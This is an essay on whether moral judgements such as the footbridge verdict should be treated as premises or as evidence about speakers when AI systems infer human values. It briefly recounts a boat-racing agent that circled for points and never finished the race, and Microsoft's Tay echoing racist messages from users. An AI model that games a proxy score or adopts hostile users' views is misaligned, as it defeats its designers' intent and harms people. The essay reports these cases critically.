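# Moral judgements as premises or as data in inferring human values

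## The question and the terms it needs

A moral judgement is a person's verdict, spoken or held, that an act, a person or an arrangement is right, wrong, good or bad. Moral philosophers argue from such judgements, and psychologists investigate their causes. Some AI developers use them as evidence of what humans value, hoping to give their systems aims that people would accept. Some of these people accept a judgement as true and reason from it, while others start from the fact that somebody made it and ask why. The footbridge case, which philosophers and psychologists have both studied at length, illustrates the difference.

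A runaway trolley is heading for five people on the track and will kill them unless it is stopped. A bystander is standing on a footbridge over the track, next to a very large man. The only way to save the five is to push the man over the railing, so that his body stops the trolley, but this will kill him. Many people say that pushing him would be wrong.

How many people judge pushing to be wrong depends on who is asked and how the question is worded. In *The Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) reported that everybody she had asked thought pushing impermissible. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, from a 2020 survey of philosophers, 56% of those who responded on this case leaned towards not pushing, 22% leaned towards pushing, and most of the rest gave some other answer. The largest sample comes from Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations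 in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*. Averaged across countries, 51% of their participants chose to push, while 81% chose to flip a switch that would send the trolley towards one person on a side track. The participants were volunteers on a popular website, and of those who filled in a demographic form, three quarters were men and three quarters were younger than 32. Thomson asked whether pushing would be permissible, whereas the two surveys asked what one ought to do, or what the man on the bridge should do. These are different questions, because someone can consistently think that pushing is permissible but not required.

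### Two readers of one verdict

Thomson accepts the verdict and asks what else must be true if it is correct. She compares the case with that of a bystander who can throw a switch to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. She thinks he may do it, though she grants that some people feel uneasy about it. One person dies and five live in both cases, so the number of deaths cannot explain why one act is permissible and the other is not. She rejects the principle that killing one is worse than letting five die, because it would forbid the bystander to throw the switch and she holds that he may.

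Thomson herself proposes that a person may redirect an existing threat from many people onto fewer, provided that the means of doing so do not infringe a stringent right of the few. Turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, but toppling a man off a footbridge does, even if he comes to no harm. Thomson does not argue for the claim about the footbridge. She thinks we may "take it to be a datum", and that the theorist's job is to explain why it is so. Her argument relies on verdicts throughout, and when a principle conflicts with a verdict she is sure of, she rejects the principle.

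Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, start from the same pair of verdicts and ask how people arrive at them. They proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death stirs more emotion than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this emotional response explains the different answers. In each of two experiments, they scanned the brains of nine people responding to 60 dilemmas. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge case, some were "impersonal", like the switch case, and some had nothing to do with morality, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. Brain areas that earlier studies had associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. In the second experiment, people who approved of a personal violation took longer to answer than people who disapproved. The researchers had predicted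 this, on the theory that anyone who approves has to answer against their own emotional response.

The two groups of nine are small, and Greene and colleagues call the personal/impersonal division a useful "first cut". Their explanation never relies on pushing being wrong, which is the important point for comparison with Thomson. Their hypothesis could be correct whether pushing is wrong or fine. They call their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and do not claim to have shown any judgement to be right or wrong.

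A judgement serves as a premise when someone accepts it as true and reasons from it, as Thomson does. It serves as a datum when they accept only that somebody made it. A theory then has to explain that fact, and may explain it as a mistake. These terms can confuse readers of the philosophers, because Thomson's "datum" is a premise in this sense. So are the "data of ethics" described by the philosopher W. D. Ross. He gave that name to the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people, and compared them to the sense-perceptions on which a natural science rests.

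The same person can use some moral judgements as premises and others as data within a page or two. Thomson describes a mayor who has put picnic tables on a disused track and promised hospital patients that nobody will ever turn a trolley onto it. A patient is eating lunch there, a trolley is heading for five workmen on the main track, and the mayor is standing by the switch. Thomson finds it plain that he may not turn the trolley. To her great surprise, some people think he may. She treats their judgement as data about them rather than as another premise, and concludes that they consider the patient's right less stringent than she does.

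### Value inference, and two things that people call values

Value inference means working out what people value from what they say, choose and do, as someone might when picking a birthday present for a friend. Builders of AI systems attempt it because a system needs a goal, and nobody knows how to write down everything that people care about. A simple substitute, such as a game score, can produce behaviour that nobody wanted. In one well-known case, an agent that had learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. If a system could infer what people value, its builders would not have to specify it in advance.

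Much of the work of inferring human values already relies on preferences. According to Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that a system that behaves in line with human preferences will also behave in line with human values. In practice, people (or sometimes another model) rank or compare possible responses, and training steers the system towards the ones they preferred. Li collects reasons to doubt the assumption: people form preferences on bad information, adapt their wants to what their circumstances allow, and say they prefer one thing but do another, sometimes because their surroundings leave them little choice.

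Another limit of watching what people do is that it gives evidence only about choices they actually face. Hardly anyone has had to decide whether to push a stranger in front of a trolley, as in the footbridge case. To learn what people care about in a situation like that, one more or less has to ask them, and they very often answer with a moral judgement.

It is unclear which values the inference should find, because the word has two senses. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out that it can mean what people want or care about, or it can mean ethical principles. They find both senses in a single passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his co-authors, who suggest that an AI system might infer people's preferences by observing their behaviour, or might take its inspiration from the way humans acquire ethical values. Observation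 can establish what people care about, but Kim and colleagues argue that it cannot establish ethical principles on its own, because a description of what people do or believe does not by itself yield a conclusion about what anyone ought to do (the is–ought gap).

Examples from Kim and colleagues show how easily a project can move from one sense to the other. One group of engineers built a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians, which worked well because the pedestrians were considerate. On a crowded New York street, Kim and colleagues remark, the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair". They also discuss the Moral Machine, a website that has gathered more than 30 million responses about accidents involving self-driving cars. Researchers used these responses to estimate how much weight people give to saving, for example, a young person over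 an old one. Kim and colleagues accept the estimates as a summary of what a population prefers, but they object to calling a car ethical because it acts on them. If a population gives less weight to members of a minority, an accurate summary will include that bias, and removing it is an ethical decision that somebody has to make on grounds other than the population's preferences.

A moral judgement fits partly under each of the two senses. It is a claim about what is right, so it belongs with ethical principles. But the fact that someone made it is evidence about that person, and perhaps about what she cares about. Anyone who uses "pushing is wrong" to infer values therefore has to say whether they are relying on the claim itself or on the fact that someone made it.

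### What "pushing is wrong" could be evidence of

The answer depends partly on what people are doing when they make a moral statement. This is a question for metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the meaning and status of moral claims.

Moral realists think that moral statements are meant to report facts and that some of them succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) treats this as the view realists share. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *Realism, Moral*, adds that realists see themselves as defending common sense. Value inference needs the stronger version, which holds that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels. Without this requirement of independence, a person who talked only about her own likes and dislikes could count as a realist, since there are facts about those too.

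If moral realism is correct, someone's statement that "pushing is wrong" can be evidence that pushing is wrong, much as a witness's statement is evidence of what happened. Its strength depends on the speaker's reliability. The statement is also evidence that she believes pushing is wrong, but it bears on what she cares about only if she cares about doing what she believes is right. Philosophers disagree about whether moral belief automatically brings such concern. In a PhilPapers survey, 41% of respondents leaned towards internalism, roughly the view that a sincere moral judgement brings some motivation with it, and 39% leaned towards externalism, which denies this.

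Expressivism is the view that moral statements express attitudes rather than describe moral facts. Luke Muehlhauser's essay *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* gives a crude version, in which "Stealing is wrong" amounts to "Stealing? Yuck!" On this view, the footbridge verdict is evidence of the speaker's disapproval, as a wince is evidence of pain, and there is no separate fact of wrongness that it could support. The verdict therefore seems to be fairly direct evidence of what she values, provided she is sincere and the attitude is more than a passing reaction.

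A third view is that moral claims are about the speaker's own values. "Pushing is wrong" would then mean roughly that pushing goes against what I value. Muehlhauser includes a more sophisticated version among the things people might mean by "ought", namely that an act best serves the result of extrapolating, in some particular way, the motivations in the speaker's brain. On this view a moral claim is a self-report, and a speaker could be sincere about the footbridge and still be wrong about her own values. Muehlhauser thinks that moral terms are about what we want and that we often do not know what we want.

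The three views differ in how they treat disagreement. Suppose two participants in Awad and colleagues' study sincerely give moral verdicts, one for pushing and one against. A realist will say that at least one of them is mistaken. If each is speaking about his own values, both may be right. An expressivist will say that they have taken opposed attitudes and that neither has misdescribed a moral fact. For the realist, averaging their answers is something like pooling several readings of one temperature. On the other two views, there is no common fact for the answers to measure, and the average describes a population.

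In the PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On a question that offered more specific positions, 11% chose expressivism. Muehlhauser questions whether all speakers are doing the same thing when they make moral judgements. One person who says "Stealing is wrong" may be voicing disgust, another giving an order, and a third making a factual claim about God's will or about pain.

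The speaker's circumstances may also influence the statement. Awad and colleagues cite experiments in which people who endorsed sacrificing one to save several seemed less trustworthy to others. In their own data, participants chose to push more often in countries where people can easily leave old friends and find new ones (a correlation of 0.64 across the countries for which they had a measure of this). They suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people may avoid voicing an unpopular view, or may avoid holding it. A correlation between countries cannot distinguish these explanations, and the difference matters for inferring values because a person who keeps quiet about her view still holds it.

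"Wrong" is also what philosophers call a thin word. Like "good" and "bad", it evaluates a thing but barely describes it, whereas thick words such as "cruel" and "honest" also describe what the thing is like. Someone who says that pushing the man would be cruel has given part of her reason, but if she says only that it would be wrong, she might be thinking of his rights, how it would feel to put her hands on his back, or what her friends would think of her.

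### The order of the task

Anyone who wants to get from "pushing is wrong" to a system that respects what people value has to make a series of decisions, and the early ones constrain the later ones. They have to decide whether to treat the judgement as a premise, as a sign of what is right, or as a sign of what the speaker values. They also have to choose whose judgements count, since Thomson's acquaintances, professional philosophers and visitors to a website give different answers about the same bridge case. Then they have to collect the judgements, and changing the question from "may he?" to "should he?" can change the result.

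Once the judgements are collected, the inference needs some account of how a person's values, beliefs and social situation together produce what she says. Some judgements will turn out to have causes that give no reason to trust them, and these should get less weight. Researchers then fit principles to what remains, allowing that part of it is still mistaken. Finally, they train a system on the result and test it, preferably on cases not used in training.

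## Premise, sign of what is right, or sign of what the speaker values

Suppose Ana hears the footbridge case and says that pushing the man would be wrong. A philosopher who agrees with her might argue that the theory that we should always produce the most well-being is false, because it permits pushing him and pushing him is wrong. The philosopher is using the judgement as a premise, and the argument would be just as good if nobody had asked Ana.

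Someone else might treat Ana's judgement as evidence of a moral fact, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature. They would reason that Ana judges pushing to be wrong, and people like her call an act wrong more often when it is wrong than when it isn't, so pushing is probably wrong.

An engineer who is building an assistant for Ana may only want to know what she values. Ana says that pushing is wrong, and people who say this usually disapprove of pushing, so she probably does. She may also object more generally to using a person to stop a vehicle. The engineer can conclude this without deciding whether pushing is wrong.

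### What would defeat each argument

The philosopher's argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are, so an opponent has to reject a premise. A defender of the theory might say that pushing is not wrong, or that the theory doesn't permit it, because everyone would be worse off in a world where bystanders threw strangers off bridges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* gives a parallel case, in which a surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Philosophers commonly treat the judgement that this would be wrong as evidence against the same theory, though further argument could overturn it.

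Learning that Ana was tired when she answered does not contradict either premise, but it might weaken someone's reason for believing that pushing is wrong if Ana's answer was their only evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that seems true to a person from the event of its seeming true to them. The argument contains only the claim, but the person's justification for accepting it depends partly on the event. So it is fair to ask whether an intuition is reliable before using it as a premise, even though its reliability is not itself one of the argument's premises.

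The philosopher Cummins would dismiss philosophical intuitions altogether because nobody can check them against an independent source. But according to the encyclopedia, this standard would also rule out eyesight and memory, since whatever we used to check them would itself need checking. That objection doesn't apply to a more modest standard, under which an intuition no longer gives support if someone has good reason to think that intuitions of its kind are unreliable.

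If we treat Ana's judgement as a sign of what is right, its weight depends entirely on how reliable she is. Suppose she calls 90% of wrong acts wrong, but also 30% of permissible ones. Her verdict that pushing is wrong is then three times as likely if pushing is wrong as if it isn't, so it should move someone from even odds to three to one. If she condemns 90% of both, her verdict gives no reason to change one's mind. A debunking argument tries to show that a judgement is uninformative in roughly this way, because its cause has no connection with its truth.

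Nobody knows the real percentages, and it is hard to see how anyone could find them. DiGiovanni, in *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, observes that a grandmaster's feeling about a chess position is worth much more than a beginner's because wins and losses have corrected it over many games. Judgements about the footbridge case get no such correction, but some errors can still be detected. The philosopher Edouard Machery argues that intuitions are unreliable because they vary across cultures and shift with the wording of a thought experiment. Climenhaga, in *When are intuitions a good guide to reality*, replies that there are legitimate ways to sort reliable intuitions from unreliable ones. Machery's point about wording suggests one way to begin. If Ana condemns pushing under one description and approves of it under another, and the descriptions don't differ in any way that matters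 morally, then at least one of her verdicts is mistaken, even if we can't tell which.

For the engineer, Ana is reliable if her words match her attitude, even if her moral view of the bridge is mistaken. The inference fails if she was lying, misread the question, or said what her friends would like to hear. Kim and colleagues mention a person whose upbringing taught him that certain jobs should be closed to women. His opinion is excellent evidence of what he believes, even though it is a bad guide to justice.

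### Convictions as the data of ethics

Critics sometimes complain that philosophers who argue from moral judgements are only describing what people happen to think. Ross (1930), in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, answers this complaint while attacking the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most good. Suppose keeping a promise would give 1,000 units of good to the person it was made to, and breaking it would give 1,001 units to somebody else. Ross does not think the one extra unit frees us from the promise.

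Utilitarians reply that the totals are never just 1,000 and 1,001, because keeping promises strengthens general trust and breaking them weakens it. The real totals are 1,000 + x for keeping the promise and 1,001 − y for breaking it. Ross then raises the benefit of breaking the promise until that total is slightly higher again, with the effects on trust included, and asks whether we now feel free to break it. He also imagines two men dying alone together, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it would not affect general trust, but Ross still thinks the promise binds. He reports that he tried to give up this conviction and could not.

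Ross holds that a theory should give way to a conviction of this sort because part of what we call our moral opinions is knowledge, and we have to test theories against it. He grants that a natural science should not be based on what educated people think about its subject, because scientists can turn from those opinions to the observations themselves. But in ethics, he argues, we can only learn what is right by thinking about it, so convictions have to do the job that observations do in science.

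This is a good argument for starting from convictions, but it doesn't show that they are accurate, just as having only one thermometer doesn't show that it works. Ross defends their accuracy by saying that the convictions of "the best people" are the product of many generations of moral reflection. But that is partly a historical claim, and the history is mixed, since many generations also passed on the conviction that slavery was acceptable.

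Ross allows that some convictions are illusory, but he thinks we should reject one only when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, much as we correct a misleading glimpse by looking again. (Rawls later built a related process of mutual correction into his method of reflective equilibrium.) This still treats convictions as premises, to be tested against one another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) points to a passage in which Ross goes further and suggests that some of our strongest repulsions may be relics of old systems of totems and fetishes. Anyone who drops a conviction for that reason does so because they distrust its source, as they might reject a reading from an unreliable instrument, and not because it conflicts with a better conviction.

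Bengson's recent account of philosophical method in *Intuition in Philosophical Inquiry* is close to Ross's on the main point and more exact about what can go wrong. He divides theoretical inquiry into two stages, in which inquirers first gather data and then construct a theory that accommodates and explains them. Data are, roughly, claims that inquirers have good reason to believe before they have a theory. His candidates include the claims that it is wrong to harvest an innocent person's organs to save five others and that it is unjust to favour men's contributions over identical ones by women.

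In Bengson's view, an intuition resembles a perception in that it presents the world as being a certain way and inclines the person to believe it. This makes its content evidence, which is stronger when the intuition is clear and vivid than when it is hazy. The person doesn't first have to establish a track record. But conditions for having intuitions can be good or bad, as light can be for seeing. Good conditions include a grasp of the relevant concepts, familiarity with the facts, calm and open-minded reflection, and alertness to bias. Falling short of them can weaken or defeat the evidence. For example, we wouldn't need a theory of right and wrong to give Ana's verdict less weight if she had not taken in that the man's body would certainly stop the trolley.

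Bengson also lists data about philosophers' practice. For example, their responses to thought experiments often come without conscious inference and sometimes conflict with what they believed before. He thus uses "data" for both facts about people's minds and moral claims such as "harvesting organs is wrong."

### Intuitions that predict nothing

DiGiovanni thinks it is sometimes a category error to ask whether an intuition is reliable. The question makes sense when someone offers an intuition as a predictor, either of a fact about the world or of what they would believe after a few years' thought. But a person who reports an intuition may only be expressing how compelling she finds a norm. For example, many people find it arbitrary to give different probabilities to two outcomes when they know nothing that favours either, and it would be strange to object that they have had no feedback on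 that judgement.

The footbridge verdict could be of either kind. A speaker who finds pushing counterintuitive might mean that the strength of her reaction is a sign of some deeper difference between this case and the switch case, even if she can't yet say what it is. DiGiovanni thinks that arguments by Greene and by the philosopher Peter Singer plausibly debunk this claim. Or she might mean that she finds the verdict compelling in itself, whether or not there is a deeper difference, in which case evidence about reliability is irrelevant. DiGiovanni still has little sympathy for this position, because no deeper reason supports the verdict. He thinks it doesn't help much if she presents the verdict as one of several judgements that fit together and that she expects to keep after reflection.

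The Pareto principle holds that if one option is better for somebody than another, and at least as good for everyone else, it is better overall. People who call this intuitive could mean that they expect to agree with it case by case, which DiGiovanni considers a reasonable prediction. But they usually seem to mean that the principle itself is compelling. DiGiovanni finds it compelling too, and doubts that evolutionary debunking threatens it the way it threatens the reaction to the footbridge case.

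The distinction explains why evidence about what caused a judgement sometimes doesn't change the mind of the person who holds it. But it doesn't settle which norms to accept when intuitions aren't being used as predictors. DiGiovanni accepts Pareto without further justification but wants a deeper reason for not pushing the man, and someone with the opposite inclinations could appeal to the same distinction. In a footnote, DiGiovanni also makes an important exception for moral realists. When they express how compelling a norm seems, they are in effect offering the intuition as a predictor of the moral truth, so they still have to ask whether it is a good predictor.

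A commenter on the post objects that the intuitions DiGiovanni calls normative are about the meanings of words. We have inner access to what we mean, and perhaps "suffering is bad, other things being equal" just follows from what we mean by "bad". If so, an engineer who asked a thousand people whether suffering is bad would learn how they use the word "bad" but very little about what they care about. DiGiovanni replies that someone who claims to understand "bachelor" but can't see why bachelors are unmarried has failed to understand the word, whereas someone who understands "bad" but can't see why suffering is bad has made a normative error, at least by our standards. The reply seems right to me, including in cases such as cruelty, where two people can agree completely about what an act involves and still differ in whether they mind it.

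An intuition of this kind can serve as a premise only for someone who finds it compelling. If the engineer does not share Ana's reaction, the engineer has learned only a fact about Ana and still needs a reason why a system should act on it.

### Why facts about judgements are not enough

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker argue in a series of papers that no quantity of such facts can answer that question, because of the is–ought gap. They begin by separating descriptive statements from normative ones. "Lying is unethical" is normative, while "Many people find deception to be unethical" is descriptive, because it reports what people think, even though it mentions ethics. They then adopt the philosopher Daniel Singer's rule that no valid argument runs from purely non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion. For example, one cannot conclude from "few people tell the truth" that not telling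 the truth is ethical.

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, state the rule as (Nc ∧ Gc) → Np, meaning that if a conclusion is normative and the premises fully ground it, at least one premise is normative. The grounding condition excludes apparent counterexamples such as "Few people tell the truth, so either not everyone tells the truth or deception is ethical." This argument is formally valid and its conclusion contains an ethical term, but the premise supports only the non-ethical half of the "either … or".

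Observations of what people judge, prefer and do are all descriptive, so a system that learns only from them has no grounds for any conclusion about what is right. Its designers can make the inference valid by adding a bridge premise, a normative claim that links facts about people to a conclusion about what ought to be done. The obvious candidate is that machines ought to reflect the values we observe in humans. Kim and colleagues consider this premise unacceptable because most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. Their 2018 paper adds that the premise defeats itself, since people who observe the values of others do not want all of those values copied.

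Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, is their cautionary example. Tay learned to converse from the people who wrote to it, and when some of them sent racist and misogynistic messages, it began to reply in kind. Microsoft shut it down the day it was released. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, quotes a press report that within 15 hours Tay had both called feminism a cult and declared its love for feminism. Tay drew no conclusions about ethics, so strictly speaking it committed no fallacy, but it illustrates how badly things can go when designers act as if the catch-all bridge premise were true.

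The robotic wheelchair is a more interesting example because it worked. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue in *Taking Principles Seriously* that its designers avoided the fallacy because they made an ethical judgement when they chose whom to watch. Anyone who trains a system on human behaviour must therefore either use every example, and have the system learn the bad along with the good, or filter the examples using their own ethical principles, which they ought to state and defend. Kim and colleagues add that the trainers cannot get those principles by training another system on human judgements, because they would need principles to evaluate that training data too.

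Bridge premises are easy to overlook, even for philosophers. In *Theories about the Ground of Rightness*, one of the Gifford Lectures, Ross examines John Stuart Mill's argument that pleasure is the only good because it is the only thing people desire. He points out that the argument needs a further premise, that whatever is the only thing desired is also the only thing desirable, and that this premise is already about value. The same lecture rejects the idea that majority approval makes an act right. A moral pioneer who defends an unpopular act may expect others to approve of it eventually, but he thinks the act is already right and that this is why they will approve.

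The majority premise has reappeared in machine ethics. One group of researchers used a voting rule to combine responses from the Moral Machine website. Kim and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning as an argument with the unstated premise that the option with the most points is the right thing to do. The argument is valid, but the premise is doubtful. Voting is a decent way to settle a political question, they say, but a majority can choose wrongly, as when Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

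### Narrower bridge premises

Not every bridge premise is as bad as the catch-all one. A better one is that a system acting for a person should serve what that person values. Combined with evidence that Ana values her privacy, it implies that her assistant should protect her privacy. The argument is valid, and it reaches a normative conclusion with the help of observation.

The premise also avoids some of the objections because it requires the system to serve people, not imitate them. Ana may tell small lies at work without wanting an assistant that lies to her. Most of us already accept a similar premise for people who act on behalf of others. A lawyer ought to pursue her client's aims even if she doesn't share them, and we don't take her to be deriving ethics from a survey when she does.

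Its weakness shows when other people are affected. If the passenger in the robotic wheelchair is late for a train and doesn't mind bruising people's ankles, serving her values gives us the "demon wheelchair" again. We could require the system to stay within limits that protect other people, as a lawyer must stay within the law, but those limits are a second normative premise, and we can't get them from studying the passenger. This matters especially for moral judgements, because so many of them are about how to treat other people. On the footbridge, an assistant that serves Ana would leave the man alone, and one that serves a person who approves of pushing might push him, but neither takes account of what the man himself values.

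Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, suggests a way to get from many people's moral judgements to principles for AI. He sees the main task as finding fair principles that people would endorse on reflection despite their differing moral beliefs, rather than identifying the true moral principles. People's judgements matter a great deal on this approach because they help to establish what people would endorse. A bigot's judgements are included, but the people he despises would presumably not endorse a principle that suited only him. Such a principle is ruled out by the requirement of fairness, which is a moral standard that does not come from the data on people's judgements.

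Gabriel also distinguishes a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. A bridge premise could require a system to serve any of these, and they can conflict. Ana may instruct her assistant to book a fourth late night this week, although sleep would serve her interests better. So even a narrow bridge premise leaves the engineer to decide what to infer from her words.

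Kim and colleagues reply to anyone who offers a bridge premise that it only moves the problem to a deeper level, because we can now ask what justifies the premise. That is true, but we can ask the same about any normative claim, including their own principles. They say that ethical theory justifies these principles and that they will not try to defend them in the paper. So the argument about "is" and "ought" shows that a designer needs a normative premise somewhere, but it gives no reason to prefer their premises to the service premise or to Gabriel's.

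### Principles that facts can test

Kim and colleagues recommend a hybrid method in which ethical theory supplies the principles and observation only helps to apply them. The method evaluates action plans, which are plans for an agent to do A when reasons C hold. They derive a test proposition from each principle, a factual claim that must be true if the plan is to be ethical.

Their simplest example is a man who steals a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. The generalisation principle requires that he could rationally believe it possible for everyone with these reasons to steal while his own reasons still hold and he steals. He can't believe this, because if everyone stole in these circumstances, shops would install security and he would no longer get away with it. Kim and colleagues suggest that a researcher could confirm this by asking shop owners how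 they would react to widespread theft. Similarly, an ambulance driver may not use the siren on every trip merely to arrive sooner, if evidence shows that motorists would ignore sirens that every ambulance used all the time.

People's moral opinions can also be among the facts used to judge a plan. A second principle requires a plan to produce at least as much expected utility as any other ethical plan available. In some places drivers think it wrong to pull out from a side street without waiting for a gap, while in others they expect it and make room. Where drivers disapprove, they don't expect anyone to pull out, so a crash is likely and the plan to pull out violates the principle. The drivers' judgement counts here as a sign of what they will do, so even a visitor who thinks their disapproval is silly should wait for a gap.

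So the hybrid uses moral judgements as evidence about speakers, and never as evidence of what is right. Its conclusions about what is right then depend on its principles, and the footbridge case shows how hard it is to get those right without consulting any moral judgements. A third principle, respect for autonomy, forbids a plan that an agent must believe to be incompatible with someone else's ethical plans, unless that person has consented. Kim and colleagues apply it to a driver who sees a pedestrian dash into the road, with another car close behind. Failing to brake is incompatible with the pedestrian's plans, whereas braking only risks a collision with the car behind, so the driver should brake.

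They note that this is not a trolley dilemma, since braking need not hurt anybody. On the footbridge, pushing the man is certainly incompatible with his plans. But not pushing him is incompatible with the plans of the five, if failing to act counts as it did for the driver. Read literally, the principle condemns both options. One could amend it, perhaps by treating killing differently from letting die, but the natural reason to do so would be that pushing seems wrong. That judgement would then be a premise again, as Ross thought it should be.

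### Fixed axioms and learned norms

Olson also wants principles that do not come from training data, but lets the system learn more from other people. Some norms, such as wearing a suit to a business meeting, can only be learned that way, because nobody could work them out from first principles. Olson thinks a prohibition on harming people is different, because a system that learned it purely from data is right only by luck, since opposite data would have taught it the opposite.

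Olson's remedy is to build in a few abstract moral axioms and require that learned moral norms trace back to them. If a Twitter user writes that people should hate Jews, as someone did to Tay, the system can keep the statement as evidence of what some population thinks ought to be done, but disregard it when working out what ought to be done. The system then uses the statement as evidence about the speaker and the axiom against harm as a premise.

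To test whether a system depends on luck, Olson adapts a questionnaire that psychologists have used with children. The psychologists ask whether an act such as killing would be all right if an authority permitted it, or in another place or time, and ask the same about breaches of convention. To test a machine, Olson's method is to train it on correctly labelled cases, then on an adversarial set that reverses the labels and includes new contexts, such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". The second round should change the machine's answers about conventions but not about moral matters. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2023) reports a test inspired by the same questionnaire. Adding axiomatic prohibitions and rules for reasoning about duties made a norm-learning model less vulnerable to adversarial training, and the model could still learn conventions.

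This is useful evidence about stability, but a system with bad axioms would be just as stable. Olson acknowledges that the people who encode the axioms are in the position of God in the theory that acts are right because God commands them, and that "because the programmers say so" looks no less empirical than "because Twitter says so". He answers that the axioms should be abstract enough to depend little on any one society's outlook, but he doesn't claim that this settles the objection. He also describes the axioms as norms that humans collectively agree upon. If that agreement justifies them, then they too rest on a fact about what people judge and need a bridge premise.

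## Rawls's procedure for drawing principles from judgements

Moral judgements are the obvious source for moral axioms to write into a machine. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (Rawls, 1951), by the American philosopher John Rawls, sets out a way to draw principles from judgements without copying whatever people happen to think. Rawls chooses people who are fit to judge, keeps the judgements they made under good conditions, looks for principles that would reproduce those judgements, and then tests the principles. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)*, this was his first published article. It grew out of a dissertation in which he had turned away from the then-influential programme of analysing what moral words mean.

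Rawls asks whether there is a reasonable method for deciding, at least in some cases, which of several competing interests should take priority. He thinks the objectivity of ethics depends only on whether such a method exists, not on whether moral properties exist, whether emotions cause moral judgements, or whether moral codes vary around the world. His model is inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports a conclusion. Inductive logicians look for rules that match our everyday sense of what is credible, and Rawls hopes to do the same for our sense of what is just.

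### Who may judge

Rawls's competent judge has four characteristics. He is of at least normal intelligence. He knows the facts of the case and what an average intelligent person is expected to know about the world. He is reasonable, meaning he follows the evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, stays willing to change his mind, and makes allowance for his own biases. Finally, he has sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake. He has enjoyed some of the goods in question, can imagine what the others mean to the people who want them, and weighs each interest as carefully as if it were his own. None of this takes special training, so a member of the public can qualify as well as an expert.

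Rawls's list of the characteristics of a competent judge includes no moral beliefs. He leaves them out because he wants to be able to argue that a principle is reasonable partly because competent judges seem to apply it. If competence required a belief in free speech, for example, competent judges' support for free speech would be no evidence for it. He chose characteristics that help people find things out. He says ideologies do the opposite when they reserve knowledge of justice for one race, class or institution, since belonging to such a group has no known connection with knowing anything.

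The requirement of sympathy comes close to breaking Rawls's own rule, because a judge who must give every interest the care he gives his own is already committed to a kind of impartiality. Someone who thinks his own nation's interests should come first could complain that Rawls has excluded him before the inquiry starts. Rawls defends the requirement as a habit that people believe is necessary for fair decisions, but fairness is itself a moral standard. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, makes the broader complaint that the outcome is too doctrinaire for a method presented as objective.

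### Which of their judgements count

Competent people can still judge badly when they are frightened or in a hurry. Rawls therefore counts only their considered judgements, which must meet seven conditions.

| Condition | Rawls's reason |
|---|---|
| The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than another. | Fear gets in the way of justice. |
| The judge does not stand to gain from the decision. | So does partiality. |
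| The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one. | People have had a chance to reflect on problems they are familiar with. |
| The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side. | Without the facts, a decision could be just only by luck. |
| The judge feels certain. | It is more useful to study judgements that seem right to the people who make them than ones that seem confused even to them. |
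| Competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way. | If competent people disagree, it seems unreasonable to have confidence in any of their verdicts. |
| The judge did not reach the verdict by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles. | A principle gets no honest test from judgements that someone derived from it. |

Rawls distinguishes the feeling of certainty from the logical relation between a claim and its evidence. The last condition allows long reflection, and even the use of a common-sense rule such as "keep your promises". It would exclude a utilitarian's verdict if she reached it by adding up the welfare on each side, because utilitarianism could hardly fail to match it.

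Rawls's requirement that cases be real excludes most of the judgements that philosophers argue about, including the footbridge verdict and Ross's conviction about the two dying men. The footbridge verdict would probably fail the test of agreement as well, since the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey were divided over it. Rawls has a sensible reason for preferring familiar problems, but the restriction makes it harder to find closely matched cases to compare. Thomson could compare the footbridge with the switch because she was free to invent two cases with the same number of deaths, and real conflicts rarely match so closely.

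The test of agreement has a drawback too. It discards contested judgements, so those that remain agree partly because they were selected for agreement, and they can't show how far people agree in general. Rawls wants them for a different purpose, as a stock of clear cases from which principles might then be extended to the unclear ones.

### Principles that reproduce the verdicts

Rawls begins with the considered judgements that a group of competent judges reach intuitively about a set of ordinary cases. He defines an explication of these judgements as a set of principles such that any competent person who consciously applied them to the same cases, intelligently and consistently, would reach the same verdict as the judges in every case.

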